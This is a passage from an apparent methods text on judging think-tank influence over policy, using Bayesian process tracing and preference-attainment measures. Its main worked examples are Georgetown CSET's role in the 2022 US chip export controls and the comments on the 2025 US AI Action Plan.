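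Missing documents can lead researchers to accept a false account or reject a true one. People who feel in their pockets for change and find none can be sure it isn't there, but failing to find a memo in a government file proves much less, especially if the agency has released only part of the file. Suppose the chance of finding the breach memo was only 0.10 under the director's account and 0.01 under the rival, because two thirds of the papers were still closed. Not finding it would lower the probability of the director's account only from 0.35 to 0.33.

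Others treat missing papers as proof of a cover-up, which can be reasonable if there is separate evidence that someone destroyed them. Without that evidence, the reasoning breaks the rules of probability. If finding a memo would make a claim more likely, failing to find it must make the claim at least slightly less likely, so counting both results in the claim's favour does not test it.

Closed records also limit how confident anyone should be, but they allow an unusually good test. When Checkel studied how officials in international organizations persuade each other, he used interviews to predict what the still-classified minutes of their meetings would show, and the minutes later matched his predictions. Biden's presidential records begin to open in 2030. Before then, an investigator could publish what they should show if the reporting requirement in his order was RAND's idea.

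### Doubts about the numbers

Many scholars who accept the logic of Bayes' rule doubt that researchers should put numbers into it. Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, argued that Bayesian process tracing, as it then stood, in many respects introduced more bias than it corrected. Zaks also questioned the claims that it makes researchers take rival explanations seriously and keeps them from favouring their own. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, replied with a much more positive view, and Zaks answered them.

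One issue in that exchange was whether rival explanations have to exclude one another, as Bayes' rule requires. In politics they often overlap. Agency staff may have wanted a reporting requirement and taken the 72-hour deadline from the think tank. Fairfield and Charman propose dividing the possibilities more finely, for example into mostly one cause, mostly the other, and both about equally, though they admit the boundaries are hard to define. Defining influence as the difference the report made reduces the problem, because without the report the final rule either would or would not have contained the 72-hour requirement. The investigator still has to spell out the different ways the requirement might have got into the rule.

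The objection about invented precision is harder to answer. López and colleagues describe a researcher with twelve pieces of evidence about why a democracy collapsed, one of them a secret memo. The researcher judges each ordinary piece to be 5 times as probable under whichever explanation it supports, and the memo 50 times. Combining these ratios gives odds of 156,250 to 1. A colleague who agrees about which explanation each piece supports, but uses 1.5 instead of 5 and 2 instead of 50, gets about 15 to 1.

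The breach calculation is fragile in the same way. If the probability of the memo under the rival explanation were 0.10 instead of 0.03, the final figure would fall from 0.84 to 0.61, and if it were 0.01, the figure would rise to 0.94. Few people could say which of the three probabilities is right. Weak evidence can also add up to false certainty. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each only 1.5 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, would raise a probability of 0.25 to 0.95.

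Fairfield and Charman concede much of this. They warn that numbers can hide vague judgements behind "false precision", and their full analysis of the Chilean case was longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases. In their experience, a day or two of training isn't enough, and students' reasoning may get worse before it improves. They think the numbers are most useful when scholars disagree, because each side can see which ratios they disagree on. Humphreys and Jacobs later argued that researchers should derive a clue's strength from an explicit causal model. This makes the assumptions easier to criticize, but researchers still have to choose the model.

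Other researchers avoid rating each piece of evidence. López and colleagues ask only which explanation each piece favours, then compute two figures from the totals. With nine pieces favouring one explanation and three favouring its rival, the first figure is the 21 to 1 given above. The second is 2.7 to 1, and it assumes that the undiscovered evidence has the mix most favourable to the rival. They reject the rival if the first figure is at least 20 and the second is above 1. Their example passes, but it would fail if the search had been even 1 percent more likely to find supporting evidence than opposing evidence. López and Bowers (2023), in *Experimental reasoning in process tracing*, instead calculate how often a researcher would find evidence at least as favourable to an explanation if its rival were true.

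Counting observations ignores how strong each one is, and Fairfield and Charman quote Leibniz's remark that evidence should be weighed, not counted. For the Norwegian reform, López and colleagues counted seven observations for the explanation and four against, which failed their own standard. The explanation passed when they counted the letter as five observations, but that brings back a judgement about strength. Counting would be especially risky for claims about think tanks, because anyone can collect dozens of shared funders and former colleagues. The calculation about biased searching is more useful, since people who investigate influence usually begin by looking for it.

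For a claim about an expert organization, it is probably best to publish the likelihood ratios with the reasons for them and to treat the final probability as a rough guide. Readers can then see which judgement matters most. In the breach case, that judgement is how often officials cite a report to support a decision they had already made, which the investigator could estimate by reading the agency's memos on other rules.

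## Applying process tracing to the October 2022 US chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a licence requirement for sending China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment for making such chips, and told exporters to expect a refusal in most cases. It did so through *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency has answered public comments. BIS would judge applications case by case if they were for chip factories in China belonging to American or allied companies. The rule also covered advanced chips made abroad with American technology, tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations already on a US trade blacklist, and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips. Factories making older kinds of chip could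 carry on as before. *A Seismic Shift*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the rule as the most expansive export control action in decades.

People who credit outside experts with the rule usually mean Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which drew on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, quotes Gregory Allen of CSIS naming CSET and the National Security Commission on AI as the two most influential institutions outside government. Congress had created the commission to study how AI could strengthen national security. Researchers from both bodies joined the White House in 2021 and worked on the controls. In the simplest account, CSET drew up a plan, its staff took it into government, and BIS enacted it.

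Process tracing works better on narrower claims. BIS and the White House made at least three separate choices: to deny China chipmaking equipment, to deny it the chips themselves, and to act in October 2022. CSET could have influenced any one of them without influencing the others.

### What CSET recommended

In December 2019, CSET researcher Saif Khan published *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, a short paper that identified photolithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, as the main weak point in China's supply chain. Only ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan sold the advanced kinds. If those two countries and the United States stopped supplying advanced equipment, Khan expected Chinese factories to fall back eventually to 90-nanometre chips at best. Nanometre figures label generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller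 numbers are newer. Factories typically make leading AI chips at 16 nanometres or below.

Advanced photolithography machines were already on the US control list, but officials often granted licences for them. Khan suggested that officials could deny these licences by default. If the Netherlands refused to take part, the United States and Japan could restrict other tools whose supply they dominated, such as those that deposit or etch thin layers of material. Khan presented these measures as options with drawbacks, including lost sales and Chinese retaliation, and wrote that CSET would study them further.

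In April 2020, Khan and Flynn recommended this option in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. They urged the three countries to refuse China any photolithography machine able to make chips at 45 nanometres or below, and to deny export licences by default for other equipment they controlled. They estimated that this could cut China's share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 percent, or from 3 to 0.2 percent after adjusting for quality.

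Khan and Flynn wrote that the allies should keep exporting chips to China "for peaceful commercial purposes", but not to its military or state surveillance apparatus. They reasoned that a general ban would push Chinese buyers towards Chinese factories, and that if China kept importing its best chips, democratic governments could decide which Chinese users got them.

Khan (2021) held to this position in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, published in January, the month Biden took office. The paper set out a decision tree of possible controls, including some on chips made abroad with American equipment or software and others on Chinese access to cloud computing. Khan intended such measures for particular dangers, such as military AI systems, nuclear weapons design and mass surveillance. Otherwise, Khan argued, the United States should "broadly permit" chip exports and avoid acting alone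 when other countries could supply the same goods. Khan's list of trade barriers to reduce included "overbroad or unilateral export controls on commercial chips".

The National Security Commission on AI also recommended export controls on China in its 2021 report to Congress, so CSET was not the only outside source of the general idea.

### From Georgetown to the White House

Jason Matheny, who led CSET before he ran RAND, became deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, a post shared between the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science office. Tarun Chhabra, also from CSET, became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. Khan and Ben Buchanan also joined the White House, as did Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission.

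The Wire China reports that the group had instructions to start on controls for chipmaking equipment during the transition to the Biden administration, and that AI chips were added as an extension of that plan. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, interviewed 33 former Biden officials about China policy. According to its account, cabinet-level officials approved the overall approach in an internal strategy paper by the summer of 2021. A first plan was ready late that year, and Biden had approved the controls by early 2022.

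The agencies agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed on how far to go. In Carnegie's account, the NSC, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department wanted broad restrictions. The Commerce Department, the US Trade Representative and above all the Treasury were more cautious. Treasury officials expected China to catch up anyway and thought American technology inside Chinese systems would give the United States leverage. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo took a similar view. Biden told his team to keep the controls narrow, but he sided with the NSC on the main question.

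Both reconstructions depend on former officials, many of them anonymous, and officials who ran a policy have reason to describe it as deliberate and well designed. Carnegie warns of "perhaps self-aggrandizements" among its interviewees. The two accounts also overlap, since both quote McGuire and Carnegie cites The Wire China for the statement that institutes such as CSET had been preparing export control proposals since the Trump years. Together they therefore provide less evidence than two independent sources would.

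### Comparing the papers with the rule

| CSET's published advice, 2019 to 2021 | The rule of October 2022 |
|---|---|
| Presume denial of licences for advanced chipmaking equipment | Presumed denial for Chinese-owned factories, with case-by-case decisions for American and allied ones |
| Begin with photolithography machines able to make chips at 45 nanometres or below | Aimed at factories making processors at about 14 nanometres or below, and listed some eleven tools that only American companies made |
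| Act together with Japan and the Netherlands | The United States acted alone, and both allies agreed to follow in January 2023 |
| Keep selling chips for commercial use, and refuse military and surveillance users | Presumed denial for the most advanced chips, whoever the Chinese buyer was |

On equipment, the papers and the rule have the same aim and use the same legal device, a presumption of denial. They differ on which tools to restrict first. CSET had put photolithography first, but the United States could not easily stop Dutch and Japanese companies from selling their machines, and Khan had suggested restricting other tools if the Dutch stayed out. The rule's focus on American-made tools therefore looks like Khan's fallback. This is weak evidence of influence, because any official who wanted to act before the allies were ready would have had to choose tools that American companies controlled.

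Acting without the allies is also less of a departure than it seems. Khan's warning concerned controls on goods that buyers could get elsewhere. In CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), the transcript of an event held three weeks after the rule, the head of BIS said that the newly listed tools had no foreign competition.

The claim that BIS adopted CSET's plan is wrong about chips. Khan and Flynn had advised selling advanced chips to ordinary Chinese businesses, but BIS set a presumption against such sales. This was a strategic disagreement rather than a drafting adjustment, because Khan and Flynn wanted China to keep buying foreign chips so that the allies would have leverage. The Treasury made a similar argument against broad controls within the government and lost. CSET's papers were on the winning side of that dispute over equipment but closer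 to the losing side over commercial chip sales.

The Wire China summarizes the work of Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan at CSET as a call for tighter control of "chips and chipmaking equipment". The summary is partly fair, since Khan did want to deny chips to the Chinese military, but it makes the papers sound closer to the 2022 rule than they were. An investigator therefore has to read the papers' recommendations rather than rely on press coverage.

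The people who wrote the papers could still have influenced the controls. Khan helped design the Biden controls, and by 2025 was arguing that unlimited sales of a slowed-down version of Nvidia's next chip would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy". Khan may have changed views after joining the government, or may have held stricter views in 2020 than those CSET published. Either way, the chip restrictions came from officials, some of them former CSET staff, rather than from a plan CSET had already proposed.

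### Trump-era precedents

The strongest rival explanation for the equipment controls is that the US government was already moving toward them. In 2018 BIS put the Chinese memory chipmaker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List, the register of foreign organizations that need a licence to receive American goods. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan 2020) reports that staff from the American toolmaker Applied Materials left the factory on the day of the announcement, engineers from other suppliers soon followed, and Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019. The case showed that withholding equipment could stop a Chinese chipmaker, and it came before any of the CSET papers described above.

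The Trump administration then went further, putting Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and, in 2020, barring factories anywhere in the world from using American equipment to make chips for the company. It also restricted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. Khan and Flynn welcomed the Dutch decision to withhold a licence as a start on their own approach, so they were partly recommending that governments continue an existing policy.

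In *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, a 2026 interview in The Wire China, Estevez described the China controls as a "continuity of action" between the first Trump administration and Biden's. He credited Matt Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security adviser, with work on the Dutch machines. The remark deserves some weight because a Biden appointee gains little by sharing credit with the previous administration, though it suits someone who wants the controls to outlast changes of president.

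The precedents explain less about the chip restrictions. Trump's measures targeted particular companies or military users. As of October 2020, the general list of goods restricted for China did not include graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, according to Khan's survey of US controls. BIS was reviewing whether to restrict AI chips under a 2018 law, so the idea need not have come from CSET, but two years after the law passed BIS had not acted. The step from denying chips to particular companies to denying them to a whole country still needs explaining.

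Trump's decisions after returning to office are a rough test of how the policy would have gone without Biden's team. In August 2025 his administration tightened the rules on shipping chipmaking equipment to foreign-owned factories in China, but it also allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. It later permitted sales of the more powerful H200. The comparison is imperfect because Nvidia's chief executive had gained direct access to the president and the White House had lost much of its technical staff. It still suggests that the equipment controls had support that did not depend on Biden's advisers, and that the chip controls depended more on who was in office.

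### Military use of American chips

BIS justified the rule by stating that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It noted that four of the 28 organizations had been on the Entity List since 2015 because officials believed their supercomputers were used for nuclear weapons work. Those four were listed four years before Khan's first paper on AI chips.

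BIS also argued that controls aimed at particular users were no longer enough, because China mixes civilian and military research so thoroughly that Americans often cannot tell whether a shipment or service will end up in a weapons programme. BIS gave this as a reason for restricting what Americans do in Chinese chip factories, but it also undermines Khan's advice on chips, which relied on telling peaceful buyers from dangerous ones. If officials came to believe that nobody could make that distinction, they had a reason to abandon CSET's recommendation.

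The text of the rule is weak evidence that military concerns were the real motive. Export control law rests on national security and foreign policy, so BIS would have given military reasons even if the main aim had been to hold back China's AI industry. Dean Ball, who worked on Trump's 2025 AI plan, called the military rationale "a nice lie" that Washington told itself. Carnegie's interviews are better evidence because they place the Pentagon's worry about China's armed forces in the debate before the rule.

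In June 2022 CSET published a study of Chinese military purchasing records, which found that the military was buying AI chips designed by American companies. The study may have strengthened the public case for the rule, but Biden had approved the controls several months before it came out, so it cannot explain his decision unless officials had seen the findings much earlier.

### Officials' changing view of AI

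Another explanation is that officials came to believe computing power decides who leads in AI. Carnegie reports that the NSC's technology staff expected AI capabilities to grow exponentially with computing power, so a small restriction imposed early would have a large effect later. The staff also used informal contacts with leading AI companies to assess the risks.

On this view, a large cluster of chips is valuable in itself, so an ordinary business that assembles one is a strategic concern whatever it plans to do with it. The design of the rule fits this reasoning. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the 2022 limits combined a chip's processing power with the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, which matters most when thousands of chips work together. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, similarly argued in September 2022 that staying a couple of generations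 ahead of China was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible.

This is probably the best explanation for the difference between the CSET papers and the rule, but it does not exclude CSET's influence. Khan's 2019 paper had already described specialized chips as necessary for leading AI research. The officials who held the new view included former CSET researchers, and their contacts at AI companies may have shaped it too. Because CSET's ideas overlap with the new view of AI, it is better to ask whether that view would have prevailed in the White House without people from CSET.

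### Why October

CSET's papers cannot explain why the controls came in October 2022. Biden had approved them by early 2022, and Carnegie attributes the further delay to interagency disagreements and industry lobbying, including an Nvidia campaign that one NSC official called "scorched-earth".

By the summer, officials had reasons to act. Nvidia was preparing to mass-produce its H100 chip, and they wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands were going slowly. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan on 2 August, and China responded with large military exercises around the island. On 26 August the government privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its best AI chips to China. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* dates the first public disclosure of those restrictions to 1 September, five weeks before the full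 rule.

Officials disagree about how much Pelosi's visit mattered. One told Carnegie that China's reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". A former official told The Wire China that the reaction made the need to act quickly clearer, but that the controls were not a response to it. Asked at the CNAS event why BIS had not waited for the allies, Estevez said that the timing "just worked out" and that the rule was ready. He was speaking in public, and linking the controls to Taiwan would have invited a quarrel with Beijing, so his silence about the visit is only weak evidence that it didn't matter. The accounts are compatible if the visit brought forward a rule that officials had largely finished. Without the visit, the rule would probably still have appeared within months, given the H100.

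### Putting numbers on the evidence

The table below uses likelihood ratios to assess three claims about CSET's research. The first is that, without the research, BIS would not have denied China the equipment. The second is that it would not have denied China the chips, and the third is that it would have acted at a noticeably different time. The rival to each claim is that the outcome would have been the same without the research. All three claims start at a probability of 0.25, and every figure is illustrative.

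| Claim | Finding | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the rival is true | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | CSET proposed denial before the White House began work | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | Rises from 0.25 to 0.35 |
| Equipment | The papers' main author joined the White House team | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | Rises from 0.35 to 0.51 |
| Equipment | Washington had already cut off equipment to some Chinese chipmakers | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.44 | Falls from 0.51 to 0.32 |
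| Chips | CSET's papers recommended continued commercial sales | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.08 | Falls from 0.25 to 0.03 |
| Chips | The papers' main author joined the White House team | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | Rises from 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Timing | Officials who explain the date do not mention outside research | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 | Falls from 0.25 to 0.10 |

Most of these judgements are easy to dispute. Khan's move to the White House gets a ratio of only 2 because an administration that already wanted equipment controls would also have hired someone who understood the equipment. The Trump-era record gets a ratio below 1 because it shows that the government had already begun the policy, which would be a little surprising if CSET's research had been essential to it.

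The equipment estimate depends a good deal on that last judgement. If the Trump-era record had a probability of 0.60 under the claim instead of 0.40, the final figure would be 0.41. With 0.20 it would be 0.19. CSET's research may well have helped officials choose which tools to restrict, and may have given them confidence that China could not easily replace those tools. The Wire China reports that the researchers who had joined the White House quickly began turning their ideas into a plan to limit China's access to the equipment, which is some evidence that the research was used. BIS would probably have presumed denial anyway, though this is uncertain.

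The conclusion about the chip controls is much more robust. Even if the papers had a probability of 0.20 under the claim, on the theory that think tanks often publish milder advice than they give in private, the final figure would be only 0.18. New evidence could change this, especially a CSET memo from 2020 or 2021 that recommended a general ban on AI chip sales, but the published record is evidence against the claim.

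A more probable claim is that BIS would not have restricted chips if former CSET researchers had not been working in the White House. They ran the office that wrote the plan, so 0.5 seems a fair starting probability. Several former officials call Chhabra a key architect of the policy. Officials would probably say that of anyone who had run that office, even someone easily replaced, so the probability of this testimony might be 0.60 if the claim is true and 0.40 if it is false. That raises the claim's probability to 0.60.

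The opposition inside the government is stronger evidence. Treasury and Commerce opposed broad controls, so a less determined NSC might have settled for a weaker rule. When BIS revised the chip limits in 2023, Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly equal to the A800, a version slowed down for Chinese customers, but the White House and the other agencies refused. This gives some indication of what Commerce would have done on its own. A likelihood ratio of 0.80 to 0.50 raises the probability to 0.71. But the Pentagon had its own reasons to want the controls and might have won without Chhabra's team. That finding has a ratio of 0.50 to 0.80, which lowers the probability back to 0.60. An investigator who started at 0.25 would end at 0.33.

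| Part of the decision | CSET's published research | Former CSET staff as officials |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment controls | Good match and some evidence of use; difference unproven and probably modest | Led the work, on a policy that Trump's officials had begun |
| Chip controls | Contrary advice on commercial sales; adoption of its plan very unlikely | About as likely as not to have made the difference |
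| Timing | No evidence of influence | Had the plan ready, but outside events and agency disputes affected the date |

CSET cannot take full credit for the influence graded in the second column, because Matheny, Chhabra, Khan and Buchanan acted with the authority of the president's staff, and Biden could have hired people with similar views from elsewhere. CSET can claim that it gave them time to study the chip supply chain before they had to make policy, and that preparation shows most clearly in the equipment controls.

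The strategy paper that cabinet-level officials approved in 2021 could change these grades. If CSET's research shaped the equipment controls, the paper or its drafts should draw on the weak points Khan identified, perhaps with a citation. If the argument about computing power led to the chip controls, the drafts should contain forecasts of AI progress, and chips should enter the plan at about the same time. A draft from the transition that already restricted chip sales to all of China would count against that explanation and suggest that some new officials arrived favoring a stricter policy than the one CSET had published.

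## Comparing what organizations asked for with what was decided

Comparing CSET's papers with the chip rule meant reading a handful of documents about one decision. To learn which organizations usually get their way, researchers need a method they can repeat for hundreds of organizations. One such method, preference attainment, scores how close each outcome came to what an organization asked for.

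### Measuring the gap

The researcher starts by collecting written positions, such as consultation responses, testimony and reports. These have to date from before the decision, because an organization may later describe the outcome as what it wanted all along. The researcher then lists the issues on which the positions differ. For a rule on AI testing, these might include which models to test, who tests them and how long before release. The list should include proposals that the government ignored, since a list drawn only from the final text would leave out most of the requests that failed.

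The researcher then chooses a particular document and date as the outcome and identifies the reversion point, which is what happens if nobody decides anything and is usually existing law. Finally, the researcher scores each request as granted, partly granted or refused, or by its distance from the outcome if the positions lie on a scale.

President Trump's June 2026 order on AI testing can illustrate the distance version. The order asked companies to submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Suppose a think tank had wanted 90 days and a company had wanted none. Without an order, the period would have been zero. One spatial measure of success is:

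gain = distance from the position to the reversion point − distance from the position to the outcome

| Organization | Position | Distance to the outcome (30 days) | Distance to the reversion point (0 days) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0 days | 30 | 0 | −30 |
| Think tank | 90 days | 60 | 90 | +30 |

If the researcher considers only the outcome, the company looks more successful because the outcome is closer to its position. Measured from the reversion point, however, the think tank has gained 30 days and the company has lost 30. In *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially*, Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall (2014) compared measures of this kind using simulations and data from INTEREURO, a research project on lobbying in the European Union. They found that including a reversion point changes the assessment of who succeeded, but different ways of including it give similar results.

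An organization's influence depends on what the government would have done without hearing from it. The reversion point is the wrong counterfactual for measuring this because it assumes the government does nothing. In May 2026 the White House was hours from signing a 90-day version of the order. If lobbying by the companies caused the whole cut from 90 days to 30, which is uncertain, the company in the example gained 60 days from the lobbying, even though it ended up worse off than with no order.

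An organization that defends existing policy also has an easier task than one that wants change, because it wins whenever the government fails to act. Pritoni (2015) therefore recommends measuring the two kinds of lobbying separately, along with each stage at which organizations lobby. Pritoni studied how Italy's professional orders fared when the government liberalized their professions in 2006, coding the disputed issues by hand and surveying experts to evaluate them. Hand-coding allows careful judgements about what an organization meant, but it is slow.

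### Letting a computer place the texts

Klüver (2009), in *Interest group influence on EU policy-making*, used a program called Wordfish to estimate positions from the words in organizations' submissions. Wordfish assumes that the expected number of times word *j* appears in text *i* is:

exp(αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼωᵢ)

Here α accounts for differences in text length, and ψ accounts for differences in how common words are. The text's position on a scale is ω, and β measures how strongly a word separates one end of the scale from the other. "The" would have a β near zero, while "burden" and "safeguards" might have large values with opposite signs. The program estimates all four from the word counts, so researchers don't have to choose the important words in advance.

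Klüver compared interest groups' positions with the legislation the European Commission proposed to identify winners and losers. The 2009 paper covered 15 policy issues, and Klüver planned to extend the analysis to 59 issues and about 3,500 observations. Studying many issues matters because a group's success may depend on the issue as much as on the group. Klüver reasoned that officials should be easier to influence on complex subjects, where they need outside expertise, and harder to influence when many groups are lobbying them.

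Wordfish's weakness is that it finds whatever difference most separates the texts' vocabularies, which might be strict versus lax regulation or legal versus plain language. It can also place two opponents close together if they use the same words to ask for opposite things, so somebody has to read a sample of the texts to check what the scale measures.

Klüver's *The Contextual Nature of Lobbying* (2011) covered 2,696 interest groups and 56 issues, and found that a group was more likely to succeed if the coalition on its side of the issue was relatively large. This makes it hard to credit a single think tank, because every member of a winning coalition gets a good score, including members that made no difference. *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) covered more than 1,000 organizations and other non-state actors and 70 legislative proposals,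 and found that business was generally less successful than citizen groups.

Yackee and Yackee (2006) reached a different result for the United States in *A Bias Towards Business?*. They analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Agencies appeared to change their final rules to suit business commenters, but not others. The two findings are compatible, since a business group can win changes to a rule even if it would have preferred no rule at all.

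American rulemaking suits this method because an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and then publishes a final one. A requested change between the two versions is better evidence of influence than a match between a request and the final rule, because the proposed rule shows what the agency intended before it read the comments. But the comparison misses influence on the proposal itself, and an agency may propose more than it wants so that it has something to concede. The comparison also can't be made for the October 2022 chip controls, because BIS issued an interim final rule without first publishing a proposed one.

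### Why success is not influence

Suppose a think tank makes 20 requests in a consultation and the government grants 12. The think tank reports a success rate of 60 percent. But 9 of those 12 were already government policy, such as continuing a programme that officials had no plan to end. Of the other 11 requests, the government granted 3, or 27 percent.

Whether 27 percent is impressive depends on how often similar organizations got new requests granted. If their rate was 25 percent, a think tank with no special influence would get at least 3 of 11 requests granted about 54 percent of the time. If it was 10 percent, that would happen about 9 percent of the time, and if it was 5 percent, less than 2 percent of the time. These figures treat the requests as independent, but a government that accepts one proposal on chips will probably accept related ones, so lucky runs are more common than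 calculated here.

Choosing similar organizations for comparison takes judgement. A conservative think tank under a Republican president should be compared with other conservative think tanks, because they would all have high success rates even if officials never read their submissions. The requests should also be similarly difficult, since an organization can raise its success rate by asking for less.

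Excluding the 9 existing policies can also hide influence. The think tank may have persuaded the government to adopt some of them years earlier, or saved one that officials were about to drop. An investigator who suspects either should study that policy separately with process tracing.

### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

Three days after returning to office, President Trump ordered his staff to produce a plan for American leadership in AI. The White House science office invited comments from 6 February to 15 March 2025 and published the plan on 23 July. NITRD, the federal office that collected the comments, lists 10,068 responses. Trump signed three binding orders alongside the plan, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the plan itself has no legal force. Comparing the comments with the plan therefore shows which requests match the administration's stated intentions.

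*What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) describes a database of recommendations that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used AI to extract from the responses. About 93 percent of the responses came from individuals, and around 95 percent of those concerned AI and copyright. IFP focused on 721 submissions from organizations, which contained 4,784 recommendations.

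Even deciding what counts as a request takes judgement. IFP considered more than 90 percent of the individuals' submissions too short and insubstantial to be useful. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, also used AI to classify the responses but discarded only 485 for lacking meaningful policy input. A researcher following IFP would leave out most of the people who asked for copyright protection and make the government look more responsive.

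IAPP compared the comments of some 755 organizations with the plan. It found that the plan reflected widespread requests for AI education, for data centres and energy supply, and for cooperation between government and industry. The plan left out common requests for guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. The White House also gave priority to some subjects that few organizations had stressed, such as "woke AI", and went further on export controls than the comments did.

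Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (*Whose Voice Counts?*, 2026) used topic modelling, which groups words that tend to occur together, to compare the subjects in the comments with those in the plan. They concluded that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and represented individuals' concerns less.

The government had already taken the companies' side before it received comments, so this doesn't show that companies shaped the plan. The invitation to comment stated that the plan should keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. The White House could have ignored every comment and still produced a plan that companies liked more than artists did. Both comparisons also use broad themes, which makes them poor tests of any one organization's influence.

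For a closer test, the table scores six individual requests from two expert organizations, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and the Technology Policy Institute (TPI), and one company, OpenAI. The requests come from summaries of the submissions in Tech Policy Press' *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy*, Government Technology, Tech Brew (2025) and an earlier article by IAPP.

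| Request | Policy before the comments | What the plan did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT: NIST, the federal standards agency, should keep developing voluntary standards for AI risks | NIST already had a voluntary framework | Kept the framework, but without references to misinformation, diversity or climate change | Partly granted, already policy |
| TPI: AI policy should not hinder innovation | Trump's January order had this aim | Made innovation one of three main goals | Granted, already policy |
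| TPI: Any AI policy should define AI clearly | Federal law already contained a definition | Offered no new definition | Refused, but hardly needed |
| OpenAI: Lighter regulation | Trump's January order had this aim | Ordered a review of earlier consumer-protection cases that might burden AI | Granted, already policy |
| OpenAI: Federal relief from state AI laws | States could regulate AI | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds | Partly granted, a new measure |
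| OpenAI: Freedom to train models on copyrighted material | The courts were deciding | Did not address copyright | Refused |

If a partly granted request counts as half, these organizations got 3 out of 6. Only the last two rows involve anything the government had not already settled, and on those they got half a point out of two. Both expert organizations mainly asked for what already existed, so their requests provide almost no evidence about their influence. OpenAI's partial success on state laws is more informative, but many others wanted the same thing, and Congress had debated a moratorium on state AI laws before the plan came out.

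The copyright request shows why it matters what happens if the government does nothing (the reversion point). The government's silence disappointed both OpenAI and the thousands of people who wanted protection for artists. But it was closer to what OpenAI wanted, because companies can go on training models while the courts decide.

Export controls are a more promising place to look for expert influence, since IFP found that think tanks emphasized them more than other organizations did. Only 194 of the 4,784 recommendations concerned export controls, and they included building location features into chips so that officials could detect smuggling. In the plan, the White House recommended exploring location verification for advanced AI chips, which is much more distinctive than supporting innovation. The main rival explanation is that officials took the idea from Congress, where Senator Tom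 Cotton had introduced a bill on chip location in May. An investigator could use IFP's database to find who proposed location features in March, then look for earlier papers and for contacts with Cotton's staff.

### Strategic silence

An organization's policy comments may leave out something it wants. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that no major technology company suggested in its comments that China should get leading American AI hardware. It attributes this to a political consensus in Washington that national security came before such sales. Within months, Nvidia's chief executive had personally persuaded Trump to let the company resume selling one of its chips to China. A researcher who relied only on the comments would have missed both Nvidia's request and its success.

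Organizations also adapt the requests they do make. According to Washington Technology's *Inside industry’s wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025), many company submissions matched the administration's optimistic, pro-industry stance, and OpenAI declared its agreement in its own. Think tanks have the same incentive to leave out advice that officials would dislike, which raises their success rate without increasing their influence. Comparing a submission with what the same organization told investors, courts or an earlier government can help detect this. If an organization drops a request when a new president takes office, it has probably adjusted to the government.

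### Positions on the EU AI Act

The European Commission consulted the public in 2020 on a White Paper setting out policy options for AI, and in 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risks. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 submissions from businesses, campaign groups, research institutes and other non-state actors. All types of organization supported some regulation, but businesses worried less about AI's harms and wanted laxer rules. The gap was wider in countries with strong commercial AI sectors. These findings cover only what organizations wanted, so measuring their success would also require comparing their positions with the outcome.

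*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, analyzed 326 of the 440 position papers from the consultation. Lake used fixed rules to classify by theme the sentences that expressed a policy belief, about 9 percent of all sentences. An algorithm then sorted the organizations into six groups with similar priorities. One group, which Lake called industry-oriented, stressed proportionate rules and workable compliance, and about 70 percent of its members were companies and business associations.

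Lake used cosine similarity to measure how closely each group's mix of themes resembled that of the White Paper and then that of the Act. The measure is 1 when two texts give themes the same relative weight and 0 when they share none. Every group's themes were less similar to the Act than to the White Paper. Similarity fell least for the group concerned with technical governance, such as standards and oversight, and most for the industry-oriented and innovation-oriented groups. According to Lake, similarity fell because a law has to consist of enforceable duties, so broad aims are left out no matter who supports them.

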